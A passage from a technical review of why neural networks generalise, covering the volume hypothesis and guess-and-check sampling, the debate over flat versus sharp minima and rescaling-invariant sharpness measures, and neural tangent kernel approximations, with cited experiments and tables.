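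Most of the original gap came from poor optimisation, since longer training and clipping recovered 18 of the 20 points and brought the training loss close to SGD's. Closing the remaining gap required a penalty that imitates SGD's bias. When Geiping and colleagues added the penalty to SGD itself, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that SGD already provides the same benefit. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradient never brought accuracy above 80 per cent. The experiment shows that training does not need randomness, though it may still need the bias.

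These runs still used random crops and flips of the images. Without any augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17 per cent, compared with 84.32 for SGD with its default settings and 90.07 for SGD after retuning. With a fixed set of ten altered copies of every image, full-batch training reached 95.11 per cent and SGD reached 95.20. Four other architectures gave similar results with augmentation, but all the experiments used CIFAR-10.

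*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that a VGG13 network generalised far better than a linear model with all 13 optimisers tested, 11 of which use gradients and two of which do not. It attributes this mainly to the geometry of the loss. However, a linear model is a weak baseline for image classification, and the results did differ between optimisers.

### Guess and check

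A more radical test, guess and check, uses no gradients. It draws complete weight settings at random from a fixed distribution until one fits the training data, so the result is a random draw from all the settings that fit. The volume hypothesis holds that, among these settings, those that generalise fill most of the volume, where volume means probability under the chosen distribution. It therefore predicts that guess and check generalises about as well as SGD. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) gives flatness as a reason why minima might differ so much in volume, since a minimum twice as flat along each of N parameters fills 2^N times as much space.

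*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues) reported that guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data, reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's on very small training sets. The method is impractical on larger sets because it needs too many guesses. A random function gets all n binary labels right with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 examples and about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32.

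Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the close match between SGD and guess and check to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient become tiny as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly. SGD then nearly stops while its decision boundary is still close to the training examples. Peleg and Hein reproduced the effect with 2,000 LeNets (small convolutional networks) and 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. SGD averaged 83.6 per cent test accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8 per cent. With Kaiming initialisation, the standard way to scale starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD rose to 96.3 per cent. Guess and check did not improve, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive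 constant does not change which class a ReLU network predicts.

Chiang and colleagues had also claimed that wider networks did better under guess and check. They compared networks with similar values of a normalised loss, calculated by dividing each network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms (each the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights). This product can be much larger than the maximum amount by which the network amplifies a change in its input, and the size of the gap depends on width. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope they measured on the data, wider networks did worse.

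Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy, which doesn't require choosing a normalisation. In three architectures, widening the network improved SGD's accuracy but left guess and check's about the same. Adding depth lowered guess and check's accuracy, while SGD's either fell too or stayed the same. They conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD and the harm from depth comes from the architecture, at least with training sets this small.

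Training with SGD almost always raised the test accuracy of networks found by guess and check, even though these networks already fitted every training example. On these tasks, the solutions that generalise best must therefore fill only a small part of the parameter volume that fits the training data.

### Larger training sets

Results from sixteen images are weak evidence about ordinary training, and other evidence suggests that random solutions improve with more data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, 2025) used techniques from molecular dynamics to estimate volumes on larger training sets. In many of their models, the low-loss solutions that fill the most volume generalised at least as well as those from SGD. The advantage was greater in narrow networks, and in one case it disappeared at large width.

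Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks of intermediate size, with about 76,000 or 152,000 weights, nearly all restricted to +1 or −1, and ten classes to learn. Guess and check would never finish on such a task, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm is a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. Each visit to a combination of accuracies makes later moves to it less likely, and the accumulated penalties show how common each combination is. The longest run took 645 hours.

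The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the smallest of their three networks. The random column shows at what accuracy most of the volume of perfect fits lies.

| Dataset | Training images | Random | Full-batch training | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
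| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Gradient training beat random sampling in every case, but its lead generally shrank as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues infer that the algorithm's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues.

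The inference relies on the lead in percentage points, which tends to shrink as both methods approach 100 per cent accuracy. Comparing error rates gives less consistent results. On MNIST, random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. For the two larger networks, the ratio also rose on MNIST and fell on Fashion-MNIST. It is therefore not clear that random sampling would catch up with enough data. Networks with ordinary continuous weights may also behave differently.

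The results also bear on the role of noise in SGD. Full-batch training had a higher average accuracy than SGD in 16 of the 18 combinations of network, dataset and training-set size, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

### Opposite effects of width and depth

Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check can fail completely or succeed completely, depending on the shape of the network. They studied matrix sensing with W written as a product of weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear activation function between them. They computed test error only on measurements perpendicular to the training measurements, because every exact fit is already correct on linear combinations of the training measurements.

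Their first theorem shows that if the training measurements and the required accuracy of the fit stay fixed while the network gets wider, guess and check deteriorates until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. The activation must be anti-symmetric (σ(−a) = −σ(a), as for tanh, sine or no activation at all) and satisfy mild smoothness conditions. The theorem allows any prior (the distribution from which guess and check draws) that chooses each weight independently from a symmetric distribution with finite moments and some probability near zero, scaled to the layer's width. For Gaussian priors, the difference from chance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k for width k.

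In the two-weight model, fitting the data can fail to improve predictions on new inputs. Suppose we draw both weights from independent standard normal distributions and keep only pairs that fit the example. The kept pairs have the form (1 + 2t, 2 − t), where t is random with mean zero. For the new input (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the training input, the output is 5t, and its spread is the same as for weights drawn without regard to the data. Gradient descent from zero would leave t at zero. In a very wide factorisation, the entries of W behave like independent Gaussians, so a good fit on the training measurements again gives no information about perpendicular ones.

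Gradient descent provably succeeds in one of these cases, the two-layer linear network with suitable measurements and small starting weights. Alexander and colleagues describe this as the first formal proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent.

The theorem on depth reaches the opposite conclusion, under narrower assumptions. The network has no activation function, the unknown matrix has rank one and norm one, and the measurements satisfy a restricted isometry property. The prior is Gaussian, with the weights rescaled so that their product also has norm one. Among draws that fit the data to within a given tolerance, the probability that the test error exceeds a constant times that tolerance then falls at least as fast as 1/d as the depth d grows. This is because a product of many random matrices is nearly always close to rank one. Most random draws already have the structure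 of the unknown matrix, and the measurements only need to identify which rank-one matrix it is.

Alexander and colleagues used 5 × 5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements, with eight trials per setting. As two-layer networks got wider, the performance of guess and check fell to chance with no activation, with tanh and with Leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. Gradient descent did well at every width, though less well with Leaky ReLU. In a separate test with networks up to ten layers deep and five units wide, the performance of guess and check approached that of gradient descent as depth increased. They could not test ordinary ReLU because guess and check needed too many draws.

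The width and depth results are not fully comparable, because only the depth theorem rescales the product. The width theorem also does not settle whether requiring a closer fit at each width would make guess and check work. The depth theorem assumes a target that suits deep random products, which are nearly rank one and could not closely match a rank-two matrix. This may partly explain why depth helps here but hurt in Peleg and Hein's image experiments.

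### What random networks already favour

The case for architecture starts from the observation that ReLU networks tend to compute simple functions even when their weights are random. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights, computed their outputs on a grid of inputs and measured how complex the resulting patterns were. One measure was the average frequency of the waves that make up each pattern. Virtually all ReLU networks gave simple, slowly varying patterns, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. Complex functions need precisely adjusted weights, which random draws rarely produce.

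This simplicity is not universal. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and with the size of the weights. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced complexity, as did layer normalisation in networks with large weights. Width had no effect. Teney and colleagues also built a network whose random functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it is useless in practice because it has no bias towards simple functions. The bias of gradient descent is evidently not enough for generalisation without a suitable architecture.

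Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that a preference of this kind can make guess and check generalise. They assume that a narrow "teacher" network produces the labels, which a wider "student" of the same depth has to learn. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero. A student computes the teacher's function if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the others have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of these other units can then take any of the Q values, so a great many weight settings give the same simple function.

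For one hidden layer without bias terms, the probability p that a random student matches the teacher is at least Q^−(dD* + D), where d is the number of inputs, D the student's width and D* the teacher's. Guess and check will find a matching student after about 1/p draws on average, unless it stops earlier at another student that fits the training data. Because the draws do not depend on the training data, the procedure in effect chooses from a list of about 1/p functions fixed in advance. The number of examples needed for the chosen function to generalise grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

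With 100 inputs, 1,000 student units, five teacher units and 16 possible values per weight, the student has 101,000 weights, but the exponent dD* + D is only 1,500. The theorem then guarantees, with 95 per cent probability, at least 90 per cent test accuracy from about 41,700 examples, which is less than half the number of weights. The assumption resembles Madhow and Wang's assumption that a small network approximates the true rule.

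Yoshida and colleagues give conditions under which a random exact fit has zero test error. The number of training examples must exceed the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of weight settings that reproduce the true rule. In ordinary linear regression only one setting reproduces it, so the theorem requires more examples than parameters. An overparameterised network can meet this condition only if it is redundant, meaning that many weight settings compute the true rule. The theorem also requires noiseless labels and an activation function that has a power series around every point, which includes tanh but excludes ReLU.

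These guarantees do not contradict the width theorem of Alexander and colleagues. The exponent in Buzaglo and colleagues' result includes the student network's width, so the guarantee eventually becomes vacuous if the network widens while the training set stays the same size. The guarantees also do not imply that random sampling matches SGD. For example, random solutions could provably reach 90 per cent accuracy while SGD reaches 96 per cent.

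The related Bayesian sampling hypothesis holds that SGD finds each function about as often as randomly drawing weights until they fit the training data would. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that this hypothesis makes similar predictions to the volume hypothesis, because networks usually start from uniform or Gaussian weights. Peleg and Hein object that the supporting argument requires infinitely wide networks. In their experiments, SGD and random sampling differed most in wide networks, which also counts against the argument.

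Pakman and colleagues make the more basic objection that volume explains little by itself. Whether a weight setting generalises depends on the test data, so the claim that generalising settings fill most of the volume is partly a claim about the data. They regard the architecture's bias towards simple functions as more fundamental, and the large volume of generalising settings as a result of that bias when the true rule is also simple.

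## Loss-landscape geometry: whether flat minima explain generalisation

An explanation older than the volume hypothesis is that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones, whichever algorithm finds them. It concerns only the loss close to a single solution, whereas the volume hypothesis concerns all the weight settings that fit the training data. The flat-minima idea goes back at least to a 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Researchers have since measured flatness in many ways, and whether the claim is true depends partly on the measure.

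### Measures of sharpness

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian gives the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, gives the total curvature. Two other measures are based on how much the training loss rises when the weights are perturbed. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise within a distance ρ of the solution, and average-case sharpness is the mean rise when Gaussian noise of standard deviation ρ is added to every weight. For small ρ, the worst case is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue and the average is about ½ρ² times the trace.

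These measures can give different results. Suppose two solutions each have 1,000 weights and a largest eigenvalue of 10. The first solution's other eigenvalues are all zero, while the second's are all 10. With ρ = 0.01, the worst-case rise is 0.0005 for both, but the average rise is 0.0005 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

### Why flatness might help

The usual argument has three premises. The first is that a flat solution takes fewer bits to record. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1. If it can be off by 0.1 either way without noticeably raising the loss, ten evenly spaced values cover the range, so recording it takes about 3.3 bits. If it can be off by only 0.001, recording it takes about 10 bits.

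The second premise is that a solution with a short description has a small generalisation gap. At most 2^k solutions can be described with k bits. The number of examples needed to guarantee a small gap grows with the logarithm of the number of possible solutions, as in Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem about guess and check. It therefore grows in proportion to k, provided the code was fixed before anyone saw the data.

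The third premise is that training finds flat solutions. The usual argument is that noise in SGD's gradients pushes the weights out of narrow minima but not wide ones.

### Large batches and sharpness-aware minimisation

The third premise became popular through an experiment on batch size. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training set. They used Adam, a variant of SGD, and trained until the loss stopped improving. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss they could find in a small box around the solution, as a percentage of one plus the solution's loss.

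| Network and dataset | Test accuracy, small batch (%) | Test accuracy, large batch (%) | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03 | 97.81 | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02 | 59.45 | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04 | 77.26 | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24 | 87.26 | 8.68 | 925.32 |
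| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58 | 46.45 | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08 | 57.81 | 12.83 | 421.84 |

Large batches gave sharper minima and lower test accuracy every time, but the drop in accuracy was not proportional to the increase in sharpness. On MNIST, a 167-fold increase in sharpness came with a drop of 0.2 percentage points, while a ninefold increase in the shallow CIFAR-100 network came with a drop of 3.1 points.

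Larger batches also mean fewer steps per pass over the data. On CIFAR-10, one pass takes about 195 steps with batches of 256 and only 10 with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributed the accuracy gap to having too few steps, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that adapting the number of steps can remove the gap entirely. Geiping and colleagues' full-batch experiments only partly support this, since longer training and gradient clipping closed most of the gap but not all.

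A more direct approach is to train for flatness. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced an algorithm, SAM, that tries to minimise the highest loss within a radius r of the current weights. Each step moves the weights a distance r in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. SAM often improves test accuracy on image tasks, and many researchers took this as evidence that flatness helps networks generalise.

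### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the standard measures of flatness can give different values for the same function. For example, a network with one input, one hidden ReLU unit, one output and positive weights a and b computes abx for positive x. On a single example with input 1 and target 1, its loss is ½(ab − 1)². The minima (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (1000, 0.001) compute the same function, so they have the same test error on any data. But the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a minimum is a² + b², which is 2 at the first, 100.01 at the second and about a million at the third.

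The same trick works in any ReLU network, because multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by it leaves the output unchanged. Dinh and colleagues prove that for every minimum with a nonzero Hessian, another minimum computes the same function and is arbitrarily sharp, whether sharpness is measured by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, its trace or the worst-case rise in loss near the minimum. The volume of the low-loss region around a minimum can't distinguish between minima either, because it is infinite for every minimum of such a network.

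The objection shows that sharp minima can generalise, but not that SGD ever reaches such lopsided settings. Dinh and colleagues accept that the good minima found in practice tended to be flatter. The objection also weakens the argument about bits less than the one about the eigenvalue. At (10, 0.1), b has to be ten times as precise as at (1, 1), but a can be ten times less precise, so the total number of bits stays the same.

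### Measures that ignore rescaling

One fix is to perturb each weight in proportion to its size. Raising a by 1 per cent then gives ab = 1.01 at both minima, so the loss rises by the same amount. The best-known measure of this kind is adaptive sharpness. For small perturbations, it is equivalent to multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of its two weights, then taking the largest eigenvalue or the trace of the result. For ½(ab − 1)², both equal 2 at every minimum.

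Relative flatness applies a similar correction to one layer, usually the last. It multiplies second derivatives of the loss by products of that layer's weights. Despite the name, a low value means a flat solution. In the example, the second derivative with respect to b is a², so the measure is a²b², which equals 1 at every minimum.

Both measures depend on the scale of a classifier's output. For the logistic loss with a single weight and a single example, adaptive sharpness is proportional to m²s(1 − s), where m is the output multiplied by the correct label and s = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Doubling the weight so that m goes from 5 to 10 lowers this from 0.166 to 0.0045, a factor of 37, without changing the predicted class. A network can therefore look flatter just by becoming more confident on its training set, which matters in several of the experiments below.

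### Tests on large and small networks

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error outside small image datasets. They distinguished a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error are highly correlated, from a weak one, that the flattest models generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. In one test, they compared 56 vision transformers with the same architecture, trained on ImageNet with different regularisation and data augmentation. With and without a correction for output scale, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was either close to zero or negative, in which case sharper models tended to do better.

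They also fine-tuned pretrained image and language models. Sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with test error. This would be expected if the learning rate helps to set the sharpness, as it does in full-batch gradient descent, where the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian often settles at a value inversely proportional to the learning rate. A higher learning rate improves generalisation on some tasks but not others. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new measure and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation, but a correlation would not show that flatness is the cause.

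Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested the weak hypothesis on a problem simple enough for proofs. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace and studied two-layer ReLU networks that differ only in small details. These are whether the network has a bias, which is a constant added to a hidden unit's input, and whether it uses one of two normalisation methods, which rescale the hidden units' outputs.

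| First layer | Do all the flattest exact fits generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | No | No |
| Bias and simplified batch normalisation | Yes, given a special training set | Yes |
| Bias and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

If hidden units have a bias, each one can respond to exactly one training input, and its output weight can store that input's label. The network then works as a lookup table. Wen and colleagues prove that no exact fit to the training data is flatter than this one, although it fails on every input outside the training set. With 30-dimensional inputs and 100 training examples, it is right on fewer than one in ten million possible inputs. Another fit is equally flat and gets every input right, so flatness cannot distinguish the two.

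The network with layer normalisation also has flat minima that fail to generalise, yet SAM finds ones that do. So even when SAM works, something other than low sharpness must help determine which minimum it finds.

### A flat minimum that fails in a convex problem

Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, found that flat minima can generalise poorly even without the complicated loss surface of a neural network. Their examples are smooth convex problems, where the loss surface is bowl-shaped and ordinary gradient descent is known to generalise optimally. They define flatness very strictly, requiring the training loss to be exactly zero everywhere within a distance ρ of the solution.

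In their construction, each of the n training examples contains 2^n random bits, one for each of 2^n weights. The loss on an example depends on a weight only if that weight's bit is 1. With so many weights, there is a good chance that at least one has a bit of 0 in every training example, so the training data don't constrain it. Setting this weight to 1 and all the others to 0 gives a flat minimum, but about half of all fresh examples have a 1 in that position and therefore incur a loss. With ρ = 0.5, the expected loss on fresh data is 1/16.

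The problem has one more weight, which affects every example. Setting this weight to ρ and the others to 0 gives zero loss on all data, seen or unseen. Yet the minimum is sharp, because any increase in that weight raises the loss.

Algorithms designed to find flat minima can also generalise badly. Schliserman and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the worst-case loss can converge to a flat minimum whose error on fresh data stays large. SAM, which only approximates this method, can end at a sharp minimum even when a flat one exists, and in other cases it generalises badly. These are worst-case results with specially chosen losses and step sizes, and they need a number of weights exponential in the number of examples, more than 10^30 for 100 examples. The first construction also has flat minima that generalise well.

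### Sharpness that comes from the data and the function

A theory of flatness should also explain why more data helps. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) compares networks trained on different amounts of data by estimating the volume of the low-loss region around each solution, using the loss on a small training set. The method perturbs the weights in 500 random directions and records how far they can move before the loss passes a threshold. On MNIST, a fully connected network trained on all 60,000 images reached 97.7 per cent test accuracy, and one trained on 60 images reached 67.5 per cent. Both fit the 60 images, but the less accurate network was flatter when the loss was measured on those images.

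The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the distance the weights could move also shrank as a power of the training-set size. For the fully connected MNIST network, increasing the training data a thousandfold reduced the distance by a factor of about 3.5.

Within a single landscape, however, flatter solutions usually generalised better. SAM and small batches both led to larger basins and higher test accuracy. Adding wrongly labelled examples, even as few as about 3 per cent of the training set, led to noticeably smaller basins and worse solutions. Most sharp minima therefore generalise poorly, but the best solutions may also be sharp, and gradient descent rarely finds these sharp solutions without more data.

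Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, argue that sharpness reflects how complex the learned function is. They trained small networks to separate points on two concentric circles, using 100 random starts for each of several progressively smaller gaps between the circles. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, yet the minima became sharper as the gap narrowed, according to both relative flatness and a second rescaling-invariant measure. The weights have less room for error when the boundary must pass through a narrow gap.

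They then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten matched random starts per condition. The training accuracy below is the test accuracy plus the generalisation gap.

| Condition | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Relative flatness (low = flat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 72.0 | 34.6 |
| Weight decay | 100 | 72.1 | 59.8 |
| SAM | 100 | 79.4 | 75.1 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100 | 80.2 | 88.8 |
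| Augmentation | 99.0 | 88.6 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7 | 90.8 | 4,971 |

The flattest network was the least accurate and the sharpest was the most accurate. This is strong evidence against using relative flatness to compare differently regularised networks. It is weaker evidence that the more accurate networks learned more complex functions. The augmented networks fitted the training set less completely, so they were probably less confident on it, and lower confidence alone makes a network sharper by this measure.

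### The claim that flatness is necessary

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. They first studied grokking, in which a network fits its training set early but predicts new data well only much later. In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, relative flatness (a measure whose lower values mean a flatter loss surface) stayed high during memorisation and fell sharply when test accuracy began to rise. Neural collapse, the clustering of each class's internal features around a single point, began earlier.

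To test whether neural collapse or flatness causes generalisation, Han and colleagues changed the training loss. Penalising neural collapse in a CIFAR-10 network did not affect accuracy. Rewarding sharpness held accuracy at about 60 per cent, compared with a best value of about 78. With the same reward, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, reached 38 per cent instead of 43. When they removed the reward partway through training and applied standard regularisation, accuracy recovered. On CIFAR-10, the relative flatness measure, which is lower for flatter minima, fell from 2,210 to 1.9.

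Removing a supposed cause is the right way to test it, but the sharp networks still generalised considerably. Their 60 per cent accuracy on a ten-class task is six times that of guessing. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the reward also conflicts with the ordinary loss, so it may have harmed training in other ways. They add that encouraging flatness does not substantially improve accuracy. They also note that their theory assumes that the training features represent the wider data well and that small changes to the features leave the labels unchanged.

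The measurements of grokking also conflict. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* found that basin volume shrank steadily in modular arithmetic as test accuracy rose, meaning the network became sharper. That method perturbs all the weights, whereas relative flatness concerns only the last layer. Both results may therefore be correct, in which case whether grokking leads to a flat minimum depends on the measure.

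Another problem is that Han and colleagues trained with an upper bound on relative flatness, which is easier to compute, instead of relative flatness itself. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that this bound can change while the network's predictions stay the same. A classifier turns its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on differences between scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5. Adding the same vector to every class's weights therefore leaves the predictions and exact relative flatness unchanged, but it can make the bound arbitrarily large. Even the common convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles the bound on average, compared with weights centred on zero.

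Opazo compared 45 pairs of models that made identical predictions but had bounds differing by a factor of 100. After one training step that included the bound, the two models in every pair made different predictions. When he used a corrected bound that ignores the shared vector, the paired models continued to make identical predictions. Opazo chose the factor of 100 deliberately. In ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the original bound was at first only about 10 to 12 per cent above the corrected one. The corrected bound is also loose. In the modular-arithmetic models, it was more than 100 times the exact value.

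Longer CIFAR-10 runs partly reproduced the original finding. Networks rewarded for a high bound scored on average 10.6 percentage points lower on test data than ordinary ones, and they gained 11.9 points after the reward was removed and the optimiser settings changed. But the runs did not consistently show networks memorising their training set first and generalising later. Three networks memorised the training set but were less than ten points behind ordinary ones on test data, and two fell ten points behind without memorising it. Opazo concludes that the experiments leave open whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

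### Cause, symptom or proxy

In Wen and colleagues' network without biases, low sharpness guarantees generalisation because it limits the size of the weights, and networks with small weights cannot fit much noise. With a bias added, low sharpness no longer limits the weights, so it no longer guarantees generalisation. Flatness in the network without biases is therefore a proxy for small weights rather than a separate cause of generalisation.

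For ordinary networks, flatness is most useful for comparing solutions with the same architecture, training data and output scale, using a measure that ignores rescaling. Even then, it failed for the 56 vision transformers. When the training data or task changes, sharpness seems to reflect the change rather than determine generalisation, since it rises both when wrong labels harm generalisation and when more correct data improves it. Han and colleagues' experiments do not rule out a causal role for flatness, but nobody has yet changed exact flatness alone and measured the effect on test error.

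The original argument's weakest premise is the first, that flat solutions take few bits to describe. The bad solution in the convex counterexample is perfectly flat, but identifying its one nonzero weight among 2^n takes n bits, one for each training example. With a description that long, the second premise gives almost no guarantee of generalisation. Conversely, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* finds that networks at the end of grokking are sharp, while compression experiments it cites find that they are simple. Theories that measure description length directly can keep the second premise without relying on flatness.

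## Kernel approximations: what they explain and where they stop

Kernel approximations replace the network with a model that is linear in its weights, so that the solution can be calculated before training, whereas sharpness describes the solution afterwards. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that training a fully connected network with a standard scaling of its layers is equivalent to training such a model in the limit of infinite width. The linear model's features are fixed, but networks that perform well usually change theirs during training.

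### From a network to kernel regression

Let f(x; θ) be the network's output for input x when its weights are θ, and let θ₀ be the starting weights. If training moves the weights only slightly, a first-order expansion is accurate:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, computed at θ₀, with one number per weight. The right-hand side can be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in θ, so fitting it amounts to linear regression on g(x) instead of the raw input.

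With squared-error loss, a gradient step of size η changes the weights by −η Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) g(xᵢ), where the sum runs over the training examples. Putting this into the expansion shows that the output at any input x changes by

−η Σ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′).

The function K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of the network's gradients at those inputs. The weights no longer appear, so we can follow training through the outputs alone. An error on one training example changes the prediction at x in proportion to the kernel between that example and x.

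In the two-weight model, g(x) is x. The kernel between the training input (1, 2) and itself is 5, which is why a step size of 0.1 halved the remaining error each time. The kernel between (1, 2) and the new input (1, 0) is 1, so the output at (1, 0) moves a fifth as far as the training output and reaches 1 when the training output reaches 5, as it did when we followed the weights.

For n training examples, let **K** be the n × n matrix of kernel values between them, y the list of labels and k(x) the list of kernel values between x and each example. If the network's output is zero at the start, training ends at

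f(x) = k(x)ᵀ **K**⁻¹ y.

This is kernel regression without a penalty. Of all the solutions that fit the training data exactly, it is also the one whose weights are closest to θ₀, so the implicit bias of linear regression carries over to very wide networks.

Jacot and colleagues proved their theorem for networks with Gaussian starting weights in which each layer divides its sums by the square root of the previous layer's width. As width grows, the NTK at the start of training approaches a fixed kernel that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. In the limit, the NTK stays constant during training. Each hidden unit changes less as the number of units grows, but the small changes add up to a large change in the output. For inputs on a sphere and non-polynomial activations, the limiting matrix **K** has only positive eigenvalues, so training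 error goes to zero. This explains why training succeeds in this limit even though the loss surface isn't convex.

### Learning speed and learning curves

If the errors on the training set form an eigenvector of **K** with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies them all by 1 − ηλ. With very small steps, they decay as e^(−λt) over training time t. Any other pattern of errors is a sum of eigenvectors, each of which decays at its own rate, so training fits patterns with large eigenvalues first.

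The rates can differ greatly. Jacot and colleagues estimated the three largest eigenvalues for 512 MNIST digits as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first pattern is almost constant across images, and error in it halves every 15 units of time, while errors in the second and third take about 640 and 890. When the researchers trained finite networks to change only the second pattern, those with 10,000 neurons per layer followed the predicted path more closely than those with 100. The narrow networks converged faster, possibly because their kernels grew during training.

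Whether this order of learning helps depends on the function being learned. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, compare two kernels, min(x, x′) − xx′ and min(x, x′), for learning sin(2πx) from noisy examples with x between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of both kernels fall as 1/j², but sin(2πx) is the second eigenfunction of the first kernel and is spread over infinitely many eigenfunctions of the second. If training stops at the best time, test error with n examples falls as 1/n for the first kernel and 1/n^0.75 for the second. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the error by a factor of 10 with the first kernel and about 5.6 with the second.

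Both rates come from a general formula for the learning curve, which describes how test error falls with the number of examples, n. If the kernel's jth eigenvalue falls as j^(−β) and s measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel, the best rate is n^(−sβ/(sβ+1)), under some technical conditions. In the example, β = 2, with s = 1.5 for the worse kernel and s unlimited for the better one.

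Theorists can also use kernel theory to distinguish real labels from random ones. Li and colleagues review an upper bound on test error for wide two-layer networks that is proportional to √(yᵀ**K**⁻¹y/n). Random labels usually have sizeable components along eigenvectors of **K** with small eigenvalues, and dividing by those eigenvalues makes the bound large. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that, for linearised networks, theorists can predict the average test error itself from the target and the structure of the inputs.

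These results usually assume that the network's output starts at zero. Ordinary random weights give a random starting function, and training removes its effect only at the training inputs. With this random start, according to a theorem that Li and colleagues cite, the error of a very wide fully connected network falls no faster than n^(−3/(D+3)) for D-dimensional inputs, however smooth the target is. With 27 dimensions, halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. Practical networks evidently do much better on inputs with thousands of dimensions.

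### Double descent

Double descent also occurs in linear regression, where we can calculate it exactly. Test error peaks near the size at which a model can first fit its training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives the expected error for independent standard Gaussian features when the learner picks the exact fit of smallest norm, or the least-squares fit if no exact fit exists.

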